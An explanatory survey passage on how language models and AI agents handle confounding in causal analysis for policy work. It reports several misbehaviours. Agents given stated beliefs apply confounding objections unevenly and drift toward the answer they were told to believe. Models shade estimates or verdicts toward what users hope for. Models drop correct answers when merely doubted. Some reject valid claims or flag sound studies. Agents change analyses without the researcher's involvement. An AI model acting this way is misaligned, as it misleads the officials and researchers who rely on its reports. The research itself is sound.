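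The two links need not be equally strong. A factor only twice as common among participants could also produce a ratio of 1.8 if it multiplied the chance of the outcome by nine. But each link must be at least as strong as the risk ratio. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of nonsmokers, so a hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found one.

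In the first version of the job-training table, the adjusted job rates of 60% and 50% give a risk ratio of 1.2 and an E-value of about 1.7. Length of unemployment is a much stronger confounder than that. Recently unemployed people were four times as common among the non-trainees as among the trainees, and without training they were 2.3 times as likely to find work as the long-term unemployed. A second confounder of similar strength, such as keenness, could easily account for the whole 10-point gain.

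An E-value is calculated from the risk ratio alone, so it can't show whether there is a confounder strong enough to explain away the result. A badly confounded study with a large apparent effect will have a high, reassuring E-value.

### Models and E-values

Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the main facts of four published health studies, which had reported 11 E-values between them. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 correctly without being given the formula. DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The formula printed in the paper works only for risk ratios of 1 or more, so an analyst has to divide 1 by any lower ratio before using it. Putting one study's ratio of 0.82 straight into the printed formula gives 1.20 instead of the correct 1.74.

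The models also had to say how likely unmeasured confounding was to explain each result, choosing "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely". DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times. The other three mostly judged confounding less likely when the E-value was higher. All three answered "unlikely" for the highest E-value, 4.25, and Claude answered "highly likely" for all four below 1.4. ChatGPT and Claude were more careful than one study of smoking and lung scarring, which had dismissed confounding for three kinds of exposure at once. They agreed with the study about people who had smoked themselves (E-value 3.69), but not about people who had lived with a smoker (1.83).

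These verdicts add little information beyond the numbers, and nobody knows how confounded the four studies were. So the test can't show whether the models would recognize a result that confounding had produced.

Each model also suggested three unmeasured confounders per study. Xiang and colleagues found all the lists plausible, but some suggestions were much more useful than others. In a study comparing the survival of Alzheimer's patients on different treatments, the obvious candidate is how ill the patients were, since doctors choose treatments partly on that basis. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini listed it, whereas ChatGPT listed diet, sleep and stress. Gemini also listed whether patients kept taking their drugs, but this comes after the prescription and so can't have influenced who received the drugs.

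Nobody checked whether any of the suggested factors would have changed the results. In a stricter test, researchers would hide a confounder that a study had measured, ask the model what was missing, and see how much the estimate changed when they added the confounder back to the analysis.

In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (2025), Lee, Lin and colleagues adjusted for factors that models had proposed, using the insurance records of heart patients in Taiwan. The confidence interval for one drug's effect became about half as wide, which they treat as evidence of less bias. But a narrower interval only means less random error, and a precise estimate can still be badly confounded.

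### What models know about the population

Without data, a model can judge a confounder's importance only if it has already learned roughly how common the factor is in each group and how closely it is related to the outcome. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of knowledge against ten sources of US statistics on subjects such as employment, health and drug use. One question was whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana. The paper compared the probability a model assigned to "yes" with the share of people that age who answered yes in a national survey. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than a crude guess, such as treating all answers as equally likely. A score of 100 meant its answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real figures.

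The best average score was 22 on questions about one characteristic at a time, such as diabetes by age, and 17 on questions that combined two to five characteristics. Some of the weakness came from how the team asked the questions. When it asked for a probability directly, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 on the combined questions, up from 17.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the models with downloadable weights, but neither beat simply predicting the national average for everyone. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had ignored age, race and income. This is a serious weakness for detecting confounding, which arises from differences between groups. GPT-4.1 had scored 0 on 11 of the tasks, and it scored 0 on all of them again when given web search.

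Plečko and colleagues argue that a model without this knowledge can't give reliable answers about causes, even if it understands the causal relationships perfectly. Their argument applies to a model answering from memory. An agency that gives the model its own records supplies the missing figures, at least for the factors it recorded. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may know more.

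### ARGUS and planted flaws

If an official has a written evaluation, a model can look for weaknesses in it. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a scaffold that does this for difference-in-differences studies. The same team made CausalVerify. ARGUS checks whether a study reports enough evidence for the assumptions behind its estimated effect, not whether the estimate is true.

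It checks eleven dimensions of a study. Several concern confounding, including whether the groups were following similar trends beforehand, whether the comparison group is suitable and whether another policy began at the same time. Others, such as the calculation of standard errors, have little to do with confounding.

For each dimension, ordinary software searches the study for relevant terms and selects up to four passages. A language model then labels each passage as directly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. If all of them are irrelevant, ARGUS records the risk as "unknown". Otherwise, the model reads the relevant passages and rates the risk as low, medium or high. The final report lists the most serious risks and cites the passages behind them. ARGUS reads the captions of graphs but not the graphs themselves, which are often the main evidence that two groups were on similar paths.

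To test it, Zhang and colleagues wrote a short, sound study of an invented environmental policy and planted one flaw at a time, either by deleting the section with the evidence for a dimension or by rewriting it to describe a bad design. In their first attempt, the planted text contained the phrases the software searched for, so the 100% detection rate was meaningless. They removed those phrases and started again. The table shows how many flaws each method found with GPT-4o, first in the original set of 11 and then in a larger set of 33.

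| Method | Model calls per study | Found of 11 | Found of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0 | 2 (18%) | 8 (24%) |
| One prompt covering all dimensions | 1 | 9 (82%) | 24 (73%) |
| One prompt per dimension, with the whole study | 11 | 11 (100%) | 29 (88%) |
| ARGUS | up to 22 | 8 (73%) | 25 (76%) |

Keyword search did badly because a flawed study uses the same vocabulary as a sound one. But ARGUS found no more of the 11 flaws than a single prompt did, and fewer than separate prompts with no search step. With so few flaws, the differences between the three language-model methods could easily be due to chance. Even the gap between 73% and 18% is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The same people wrote both the list of dimensions and the flaws, so the test mainly shows that GPT-4o can recognize problems it has been told to look for.

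All three flaws that ARGUS missed in the first set were deleted sections. It found nothing relevant and recorded "unknown", which the test counts as a failure. An official might disagree, since it is useful to know, for example, that ARGUS found no evidence in a report on whether another policy began at the same time.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than GPT-4o, found 30 of the 33 flaws inside ARGUS. But it also rated nine of the eleven dimensions of the sound version as medium or high risk, compared with one for GPT-4o. Some of those warnings may have been reasonable, since a strict reader could fairly object to so short a study. But a model that objects to nearly everything can't help an official tell a sound evaluation from a flawed one.

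### When the model finds no evidence

Real papers were harder for ARGUS. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 26 economics papers, none of them about climate policy in the narrow sense, and it answered "unknown" for about 40% of its judgements. To find out whether the evidence was missing, they asked two outside readers to rate five of the papers on all eleven dimensions, which gave 55 ratings. ARGUS answered "unknown" for 22 of them, but in 19 of those 22, both readers had found relevant evidence in the paper.

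So "unknown" usually meant that the search had failed, but an official could easily misread it as a criticism of the researchers for leaving something out. It is still better than an invented answer, as long as the wording makes the reason clear.

When ARGUS did give a rating, it was usually too harsh. It rated the risk higher than the readers did in 25 of 33 cases, and never lower. It rated 24 of them high risk, whereas the readers rated only two of all 55 high. Most of the excess arose when the search returned only partly relevant passages. A full-length paper nearly always contains some passage with the right vocabulary, so the search returns it even if it lacks the required evidence. The model then reports the evidence as missing, which counts as high risk. This happened in 19 of the 22 cases where the search found only partly relevant passages.

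Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that lowers a high rating to medium if the search found only partly relevant passages. The rule raised exact agreement with the readers from 8 to 25 of the 33 cases. But the readers rated 26 cases medium, so a program that always answered "medium" would have agreed with them slightly more often. They also derived the rule from the same five papers, so its value for other papers is unknown.

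Allowing a model to abstain is not enough to make it do so. In another version of the test, GPT-4o read each whole paper in a single prompt and could answer "unknown", but was told to do so sparingly. It gave that answer once in 275 judgements. On the same papers, ARGUS answered "unknown" 39% of the time, because its procedure requires that answer when the search finds nothing. The single-prompt answers may often have been justified, since the evidence was usually there. But an official who wants a model to report missing evidence probably can't rely on giving it the option.

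### Agreement with human raters

Researchers who combine the results of many studies rate each one for bias. For non-randomized studies, the standard tool is ROBINS-I, which covers seven domains, beginning with confounding. A Mayo Clinic team that included Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Fast and GPT-5.2 Instant apply it to 171 studies that two groups of human reviewers had already rated. Claude agreed with the reviewers 14% to 69% of the time, depending on the domain. On the overall rating, Gemini agreed 40% of the time and GPT 23%. The team used only ratings on which the human reviewers had agreed with each other, so the models would probably have done worse on more debatable studies.

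Claude was also the most consistent of the three models. When it rated the same study twice, it gave the same answer 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the domain. An official who got the same answer twice would have felt reassured, even though that answer would often have differed from the human one.

*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate result for confounding, using a similar tool called the Navigation Guide. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini on 128 studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The model read passages that two human reviewers had selected, then rated the risk of bias in eight domains as low, probably low, probably high or high. When the ratings were grouped into low and high, the model agreed with the reviewers on confounding in 114 of the 128 studies (89%).

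An expert then rechecked the 14 disagreements about confounding and agreed with the model's rating in nine. That is encouraging, but the expert could see which rating came from the model, and nobody rechecked the cases where the model and the reviewers had agreed. When the team ran the test five times, GPT-5-mini gave identical ratings for confounding in only 52% of the studies, though its ratings stayed on the same side in 91%.

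The agreement figures overstate how well GPT-5-mini finds flaws, because most of the studies were sound. Across all eight domains, the model matched the reviewers' exact rating 64.5% of the time, while the two reviewers matched each other 81% of the time. Rating everything "low" would have matched 92% of the final human ratings without identifying any flaws.

Accuracy also depends on the type of assessment tool. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* describes earlier tests on randomized trials in which models were more than 85% accurate with an explicit checklist, but as little as 57% accurate in some domains of a tool that requires more judgement. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, found that ChatGPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on the overall risk of bias in only about 51%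 of 75 randomized trials. Assessing confounding requires judgement because a reviewer has to decide which factors a study should have measured.

### Missed flaws and excessive warnings

GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human reviewers in 33% of its ratings and more lenient in only 3%. Adam and colleagues found that the model often treated missing information as a sign of bias, while the reviewers tended to assume that the researchers had followed standard practice. But of the 25 items that the reviewers rated as probably high risk, GPT-5-mini rated 10 as low or probably low. It also flagged roughly 70 items that the reviewers considered sound.

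If a model misses confounding, an official may expand a program that doesn't work or close one that does. The mistake can last for years because nothing prompts anyone to look again. An unnecessary warning takes time to check and may lead the official to discard a sound evaluation. People who get groundless warnings, like the ones about Simpson's paradox in the Dutch grant data, also learn to ignore later ones.

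A hypothetical official has 100 evaluations, 20 of which have a serious flaw. The table shows what this trade-off would look like if models performed as they did inside ARGUS on the 33 planted flaws.

| Model | Flaws found | Flaws missed | Sound evaluations flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 5 | 7 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 2 | 65 | 22% |

Suppose that an expert review costs $100,000 and always finds the flaw, and that acting on a flawed evaluation costs $1 million. A review is then worth paying for if the chance of a flaw is above 10%. With GPT-4o, the official should review the 22 flagged evaluations and accept the other 78, of which about 6% are flawed. With Claude Opus 4.8, even the 17 evaluations without a warning have about a 12% chance of a flaw, so the official should review all 100. Claude finds more flaws than GPT-4o, but its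 warnings don't change any decision, because 20% of all the evaluations are flawed and the official would have reviewed every one without a model.

If a review cost only $10,000, the official should review every evaluation, whichever model gave the advice, because even those GPT-4o did not flag would be too risky to accept. The GPT-4o figures are also too favorable, since the model gave far too many high ratings on the five real papers.

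## The same data analysed under different expectations

A model's advice can mislead even when all its warnings of confounding are correct, if it gives them mostly for results that contradict its expectations. Suppose an official has 100 evaluations of training courses that have no effect, and confounding makes half of the courses look helpful and half look harmful. An advisor that expects training to work flags the confounding in 40 of the 50 unfavorable evaluations but in only 10 of the 50 favorable ones. All 50 warnings are correct, but once the official sets the flagged evaluations aside, 40 of the remaining 50 favor the courses. An advisor that flagged half of the evaluations on each side would have left 25 favorable and 25 unfavorable.

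Both advisors find 50% of the flaws, so a test that only counts detected flaws would give them the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to give a model the same data under different expectations. The drink experiment did this by calling the drink either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. Several studies from 2026 do it by changing the beliefs or wishes in the prompt.

### Immigration and support for welfare

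In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents survey data on about 152,000 people from 46 countries and asked them how immigration affects public support for welfare programs. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could write and run code. In a short paragraph of the prompt, the researchers told each agent that it was a scientist with strong views either for or against immigration, and described what it believed the existing evidence showed. They also told every agent to analyze the data rigorously.

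Each agent worked in ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round with all its earlier results in view. After the last round, it chose one of the 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief. They did the same for three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

The immigration estimates measure how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. In an earlier project, 42 human research teams with known views on immigration analyzed the same data. The average estimates of teams with opposing views were 2.8 percentage points apart. The two groups of agents were about 2.0 points apart, or 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged on the other three questions.

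Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The agents' estimates were still 0.8 points apart, so this gap must come from which analyses the agents tried and which one they chose to report.

Two of the agents ran simple regressions that pooled people from all the countries, and both found slightly less support for welfare where there were more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a result, calling the estimates "consistently negative". The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country with itself over time instead.

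The pro-immigration agent had a good point, because countries with many immigrants differ from other countries in wealth, history and existing welfare programs, and any of these could affect attitudes. The anti-immigration agent had a hint of confounding in its own notes, where one estimate shrank from −0.0020 to −0.0007 after it adjusted for individual characteristics. Only the agent with an unwelcome result raised the objection, although both ran on the same model and presumably could have raised it.

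But correcting for that confounding didn't reliably favor the pro-immigration side. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses that had passed a review, including some by agents with no stated belief. Comparing each country with itself over time made a positive estimate somewhat less likely (an odds ratio of 0.75). The choice of immigration measure mattered far more. Estimates tended to be negative when analyses used the existing immigrant population and positive when they used recent migration, which pro-immigration agents used more often. A sound objection can therefore lead an agent to keep searching, and the agent may then, for reasons unrelated to the objection, reach an answer that matches its stated belief.

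In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on average. The gap widened with each round, and again when the agents picked a main finding. A single analysis may therefore be less affected by the agent's beliefs than a long search. The experiment also put more pressure on the agents than most officials would, because it presented the belief as the agent's own and reminded the agent of it before every round.

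### Reviews of the finished analyses

A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the 160 main findings and passed 137 (86%) as free of major errors. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the findings, with three reviewers for each, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. The reviewers saw about as much detail as a published article gives on the outcome, sample, controls and method. They did not see the other 99 analyses the agent had run.

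The pass rates show that an official could not have spotted the agents' beliefs by looking for bad methods, but an analysis could pass without dealing with confounding. Reviewers had instructions not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable study of the same survey would share, and unmeasured confounding is usually one of those. Another agent had also repaired faulty calculations of uncertainty before the review, which probably raised the pass rate.

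The reviews were not very consistent either. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would agree about as often, so one reviewer's pass does little to predict what another would decide.

### Estimates and verdicts

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration data but found that a stated belief had much less effect. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. One prompt was neutral, and another told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies.

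The belief changed the mix of methods somewhat, although no single change was large enough to rule out chance. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Claude Code concluded in favor of the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3. With only 20 runs per prompt, increases that small could easily be chance, but the test could also have missed a moderate real effect.

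The two studies differ in ways that might explain the contrast. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should produce a smaller gap. Miao and colleagues' agents also had to pick a single main finding after ten reminders of their perspective. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, each agent wrote a plan before analysing the data, and the comparison averaged all of the agent's estimates. Model age is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with GPT-5.4, a close predecessor of GPT-5.5. An official can control the set-up, so it would help to know which feature matters, but neither study varied them one at a time.

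Alizadeh and colleagues also examined an agent's estimates separately from its verdict, the conclusion it draws from them. When an explicit instruction favored one answer, the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed almost the same. Codex's verdicts changed little. Claude Code often stated no standard of proof and rarely loosened a stated one. Under the instruction, 12 of its 20 plans gave no rule for turning estimates into a verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. Nine of the neutral plans also lacked a rule, but only two of those runs supported it.

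An official who checked the numbers in such a report would find no errors, but one who read only the summary would reach a conclusion the numbers didn't support. Zhang and Coston found the opposite problem in their child welfare requests, where models often explained the difficulty correctly but then wrote code that ignored it. Checking only the calculations or only the explanation would miss one of these two failures.

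We can't tell from either immigration study which agents were right, because nobody knows the true effect. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating the prices of 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. They built in price rises of 7% to 10% in three of six departments and none in the rest, so the true average rise by the end was about 4.2%. A standard analysis that averages over the whole period after the merger gives 1.8%, because prices rose gradually.

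Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models the same data with either a neutral request or one that made clear which answer the user hoped for. Several of the most accurate models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, reported much smaller effects when the user hoped for none. Allen and Peterson suggest that more skilled models may be easier to sway because they have more defensible methods to choose from and may also be better at guessing what the user wants.

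This doesn't mean an official should prefer a weaker model. The stability measure records only how much an estimate changes, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every request scores perfectly. The fourteen models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that newer models gave stable estimates, though on a different task.

### Challenges from the user

An official can also influence a model after it has answered, by objecting or asking it to think again. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* tested this with 304 short written cases in which a model had to judge whether causal reasoning was valid or flawed. "Sycophancy" in the title means a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

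The wider set of 454 cases includes examples of Simpson's paradox. In one, Department A of a university admits a smaller share of its applicants overall than Department B, but a larger share of both its science applicants and its humanities applicants. When asked whether Department A is less fair, the model should not conclude from the totals that it is.

The test applied two kinds of pressure. In one, the user called the flawed conclusion obvious and said that colleagues agreed. This had almost no effect on most of the models, even though the paper's key findings emphasize social pressure. In the other, the user said that the model's answer might be wrong and asked it to reconsider, whatever the answer had been, which harmed the models' performance far more.

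| Model | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 13% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 38% | 33% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 75% | 100% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 76% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 21% | 100% | 87% |

The request to reconsider didn't indicate a preferred answer, so in most of these reversals the models weren't agreeing with the user's opinion. They seem to have treated doubt alone as evidence of a mistake. GPT-5.2, the newest of the five, was much steadier than the other models that had started with high accuracy, but it was still slightly less accurate after the challenge. Models from late 2026 may be steadier.

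A user's habits can bias the advice they get from a neutral model. If an official asks "Are you sure?" only after an unwelcome warning, the model may withdraw correct warnings but has no chance to correct mistaken endorsements. If GPT-5.2's rates applied, the model would withdraw about one in eight correct warnings this way.

Some models rejected sound claims without any pressure. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose 60% rejection rate was mentioned earlier, rejected the claim that striking a match had caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and a lack of wind were also necessary. On the same claims about simple associations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 40% of the valid ones, GPT-5.2 rejected 10% and GPT-4 Turbo rejected none. By Claude 3.5 Haiku's standard, no program could be credited with any outcome, because every program also needs staff, participants and a functioning economy.

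GPT-5.2 was far more hesitant about what would have happened otherwise, and answered "it depends" in 92% of those cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the answer key is inconsistent. In one case, Alice presses a button and a light turns on. The correct answer in the key is that nobody can tell whether the light would have stayed off if she hadn't pressed the button. In another, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, but "it depends" counts as a failure in the paper. The two cases are practically the same, and GPT-5.2's caution seems reasonable in both.

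The paper proposes having a second model check, without knowing the right answer, that each answer follows from the reasoning given for it. This would catch a model that names a confounder and then endorses the claim anyway. It would probably not have caught either of the immigration agents described earlier, because each agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning. Their uneven treatment of confounding is visible only when someone reads the two side by side.

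### Many analyses of one dataset

Readers could judge a finding more easily if they knew what other reasonable analyses of the same data would have found. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets by four AI models from 2025. Each prompt fixed the quantity to estimate. An AI auditor read the full record of every analysis, including the code, and passed 67% of them. The analyses that passed still often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

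The prompts ranged from strong skepticism to strong pressure for a particular answer. The share of passing runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those extremes, depending on the dataset. The largest difference came from a randomized trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down. Randomization rules out confounding, but the agents could still decide, for example, whether to drop unusually long or short tasks. So an agency that assigned program places by lottery would still have reason to ask what other analyses an agent had tried.

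Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. Agents with different beliefs, and some with none, analyze the data many times and log every result, and a reviewing model removes analyses with major errors. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the log, then:

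m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

In a hypothetical example, a consultant reports that a training course raised employment by 12 percentage points. The agency has agents log 1,000 acceptable analyses of the same records, and 15 of them find a gain of at least 12 points. Doubling the smaller tail probability, 0.015, gives an m-value of 0.03. Very few acceptable analyses give a result that far from the middle, so the agency should ask why the consultant chose this one. Suppose the consultant had instead reported a gain of 6 points, with 420 analyses finding at least that much and 600 finding that much or less. The m-value would then be 0.84, and the result would be typical.

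A p-value measures how often new samples of data, analysed the same way, would give a result at least this extreme if the course had no effect. The m-value instead varies the analysis while keeping the data fixed. A result can have a tiny p-value and still depend on one unusual choice in the analysis.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams that studied immigration. If these analyses had been typical of those in the agents' log, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results, compared with 17% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting.

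Some of the excess could also come from sensible human methods that the agents rarely tried. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that did not appear in the log. Alizadeh and colleagues compared analyses choice by choice and likewise found that Claude Code's analyses were less similar to the human ones than the human ones were to one another.

The m-value also can't show whether the typical analysis is right. In the lottery version of the job-training table, most agents might split people by their month-three status because the column looks like a useful control. A gain of 10 points would then be typical, and the correct answer, a loss of 14 points, would have a very low m-value. An unmeasured confounder would distort every analysis in the log, so the m-value would still look normal.

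### Reanalyses of published studies

Gao and Xiao (2026) applied the same idea to published research with newer models in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to reanalyze 324 papers on 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a change in state law that researchers use in place of a randomized trial. For each paper, the agents tried to reproduce the main estimate, then combined the reasonable options for the four to eight most important choices in the analysis, which gave a median of 192 versions.

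The procedure limits the opportunity for uneven judgment. One agent lists the options and another rates them against written rules. The second agent also fixes the full set of analyses and the method for measuring uncertainty before anyone has seen an alternative result. Among other things, it must reject any analysis that controls for a variable the treatment affects. Splitting the lottery trainees by month-three status makes this mistake. The agents had read the published papers, including the original findings, but had no results showing which options would confirm those findings.

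The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Where a paper claimed an effect in a particular direction, on average 68% of the alternative analyses estimated an effect in the same direction, but only 25% did so with a p-value below 0.10. For 23% of the papers, no alternative analysis met both conditions.

These low figures do not mean most of the papers are wrong. The agents usually had to rebuild the data from newer versions of the original databases. They reproduced 83% of the estimates when they could find the researchers' data or code, and 39% when they couldn't. A true effect can also lose statistical significance when an alternative analysis adds noise. Gao and Xiao warn against expecting a credible study to hold up under every alternative analysis.

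The results suggest that the original choices mattered. Among the papers whose main estimate the agents could reproduce, the researchers' own analysis supported the claim in 81% of cases, even with the agents' method for measuring uncertainty. Support fell to 64% when one choice was changed and to 47% when three or more were changed. Researchers may have picked versions that favored their claims. They may also have known their data better than the agents did, in which case changing their choices would make an analysis worse.

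*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a companion study, had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data without giving them any belief to defend. The agents still disagreed, though their methods varied less than those of human teams. On one hypothesis, about trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95% of the variation. Written reviews by other agents barely reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, mainly because they copied what they saw. Agreement among agents that have read one another's work therefore does little to confirm a result.

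The same study reanalysed ten published papers, again with separate agents to list, rate, run and check the options. In three cases, the rating agent judged the paper's own main choice invalid. One paper had selected its sample using a variable that the treatment affected. This shows that trained researchers also make the month-three mistake, and that a model with explicit rules can catch it.

### Human analysts and the record that agents leave

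One could reply that people are no better. The human teams in the immigration project differed from one another more than the agents did, and their conclusions also did not always match their statistical results. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the share of supportive statistical results explained only about a third of the variation in the conclusions of the full project's 73 teams. An official who rejects AI advice because expectations can influence it would have to reject a consultant's advice for the same reason.

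The agents compare less favorably on statistical significance. Miao and colleagues found that opposing agents differed in the strength of their statistical evidence about nine times as much as opposing human teams did. An official who looks mainly at whether a result is significant would therefore have seen more conflict between the agents than between the human teams. Human teams also bring varied beliefs to a question, which may partly cancel out, whereas many public agencies could end up using the same model with similar prompts.

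One clear advantage of agents is that they can record every analysis they try, which people rarely do. Nobody could have reconstructed the drift over ten rounds from a human team's published paper. Work by Bertran and colleagues suggests that such records help reviewers. Their auditor, which could read everything, excluded more than half of the runs in which the prompt pushed for a particular answer, compared with about 22% of the others. But the results of the remaining runs were still skewed toward the answer the prompt favored.

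A record also covers only the run it comes from. One run in the immigration experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone who wanted a particular answer could order 20 runs for about $34 and report only the most convenient one. That run's log would be complete and accurate, with all 100 of its analyses, but it would not include the other 19 runs.

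## Use in policy work and what human reviewers catch

Most published accounts of governments using language models describe tools that find and summarize evidence, not tools that estimate effects. One example is Policy Atlas, which the British innovation charity Nesta built to search policy research from around the world. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports pilots with 40 users at the UK's Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office. The users had the tool for several weeks and tried it on live policy questions.

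A research officer at the health department found that the tool saved a lot of time when answering a request about what other countries do and how strong the evidence is. But understanding and weighing that evidence, which includes checking for confounding, took as long as before. Nesta collected usage data, chat messages and short interviews, which show what users valued but not whether the summaries were right about which studies to trust.

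A tool that only finds evidence can still mislead an official about confounding. Suppose it finds five studies that make unadjusted comparisons between trainees and other people, and one study that uses a lottery for training places. If all five are confounded in the same direction, a summary that reports the balance of the evidence will favor the biased result by five studies to one. Nesta also sees a role for such tools in scrutinizing departments' proposals and testing spending plans, where spotting bad comparisons would matter much more.

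Other public bodies use AI in similar ways. The People Lab at Harvard is developing PolicyBot, a chatbot that summarizes research and coaches officials in judging how strong and applicable it is. The OECD's *AI in Government* lists examples such as Norwegian auditors who used AI to classify more than 300,000 police cases and a European Commission tool that summarizes policy documents. It also includes an analysis of the effects of 1,500 environmental policies in 41 countries, which looked for the combinations that had reduced emissions. The OECD calls the method AI, but it may not have been a language model.

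### Estimates made with AI agents

Some researchers who advise governments now use AI agents to estimate effects. *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (Wallsten, 2026) describes a study of six American broadband subsidy programs. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, produced the report in about two weeks, instead of the year it would have taken with a research assistant.

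These subsidies are easy to misjudge because internet companies also expand without them. Counting new connections in funded areas would credit the subsidies with that growth too. Wallsten compared funded areas with similar unfunded ones from 2015 to 2025 and concluded that the programs had mostly paid for service that was coming anyway. The programs with credible comparison groups brought service forward by about a year, at a cost of a few thousand dollars per location.

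Wallsten chose the questions, the designs and the comparison groups. Anthropic's Claude assembled the data, wrote the code and ran the regressions. Wallsten read only some of the code. OpenAI's Codex then wrote its own code to repeat the regressions. Of the 563 numbers in the tables, 561 matched, and the other two were rounding errors.

Comparing the numbers is a good check for coding mistakes. But Codex used the same comparison groups and mostly the same data, so the numbers would have matched just as well if the funded areas had differed from the unfunded ones in some unrecorded way. The account shows that an expert can hand over most of the labor. It doesn't test whether a model would have chosen suitable comparison groups, because Wallsten chose them himself.

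Paperwright, a system built by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, picks a question, finds data, runs the analysis, writes the paper and sends it through its own referees. In the podcast *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, Furman (2026) tells Wallsten that he typed one sentence about the effects of Britain's minimum wage increase and had a 90-page paper three hours later. Wallsten asked how anyone will decide which studies to believe if every side in a debate can produce competent-looking ones overnight. Officials can no longer assume that whoever produced a long, polished report spent months with the data.

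By early 2026, 81% of the 1,260 social scientists surveyed in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% used agents that write and run analysis code. The survey didn't cover officials.

Experienced users have caught agents making basic mistakes. In *Claude Code 33*, Velikov summarizes a case from Scott Cunningham, a Baylor University economist who has written about difference-in-differences. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared the two groups after the policy without accounting for where each group started, then presented the result as confidently as a correct one.

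Leaving out the earlier gap brings back the confounding that difference-in-differences is meant to remove. Suppose the share of participants with jobs rises from 35% before a program to 48% afterward, while the share among other people rises from 59% to 62%. The gap between the groups goes from −24 points to −14, so difference-in-differences gives a gain of 10 points. An official who received only the −14 would have no reason to suspect that a step was missing.

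In *Claude Code 50*, Cunningham reports that agents changed parts of an analysis without his involvement, even after he made them read a guide to difference-in-differences that warned against common errors. The agents also didn't appear to be estimating any particular quantity, such as the effect on participants or the effect on everyone. He concludes that researchers will have to get good at verification.

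### How Project APE produces a paper

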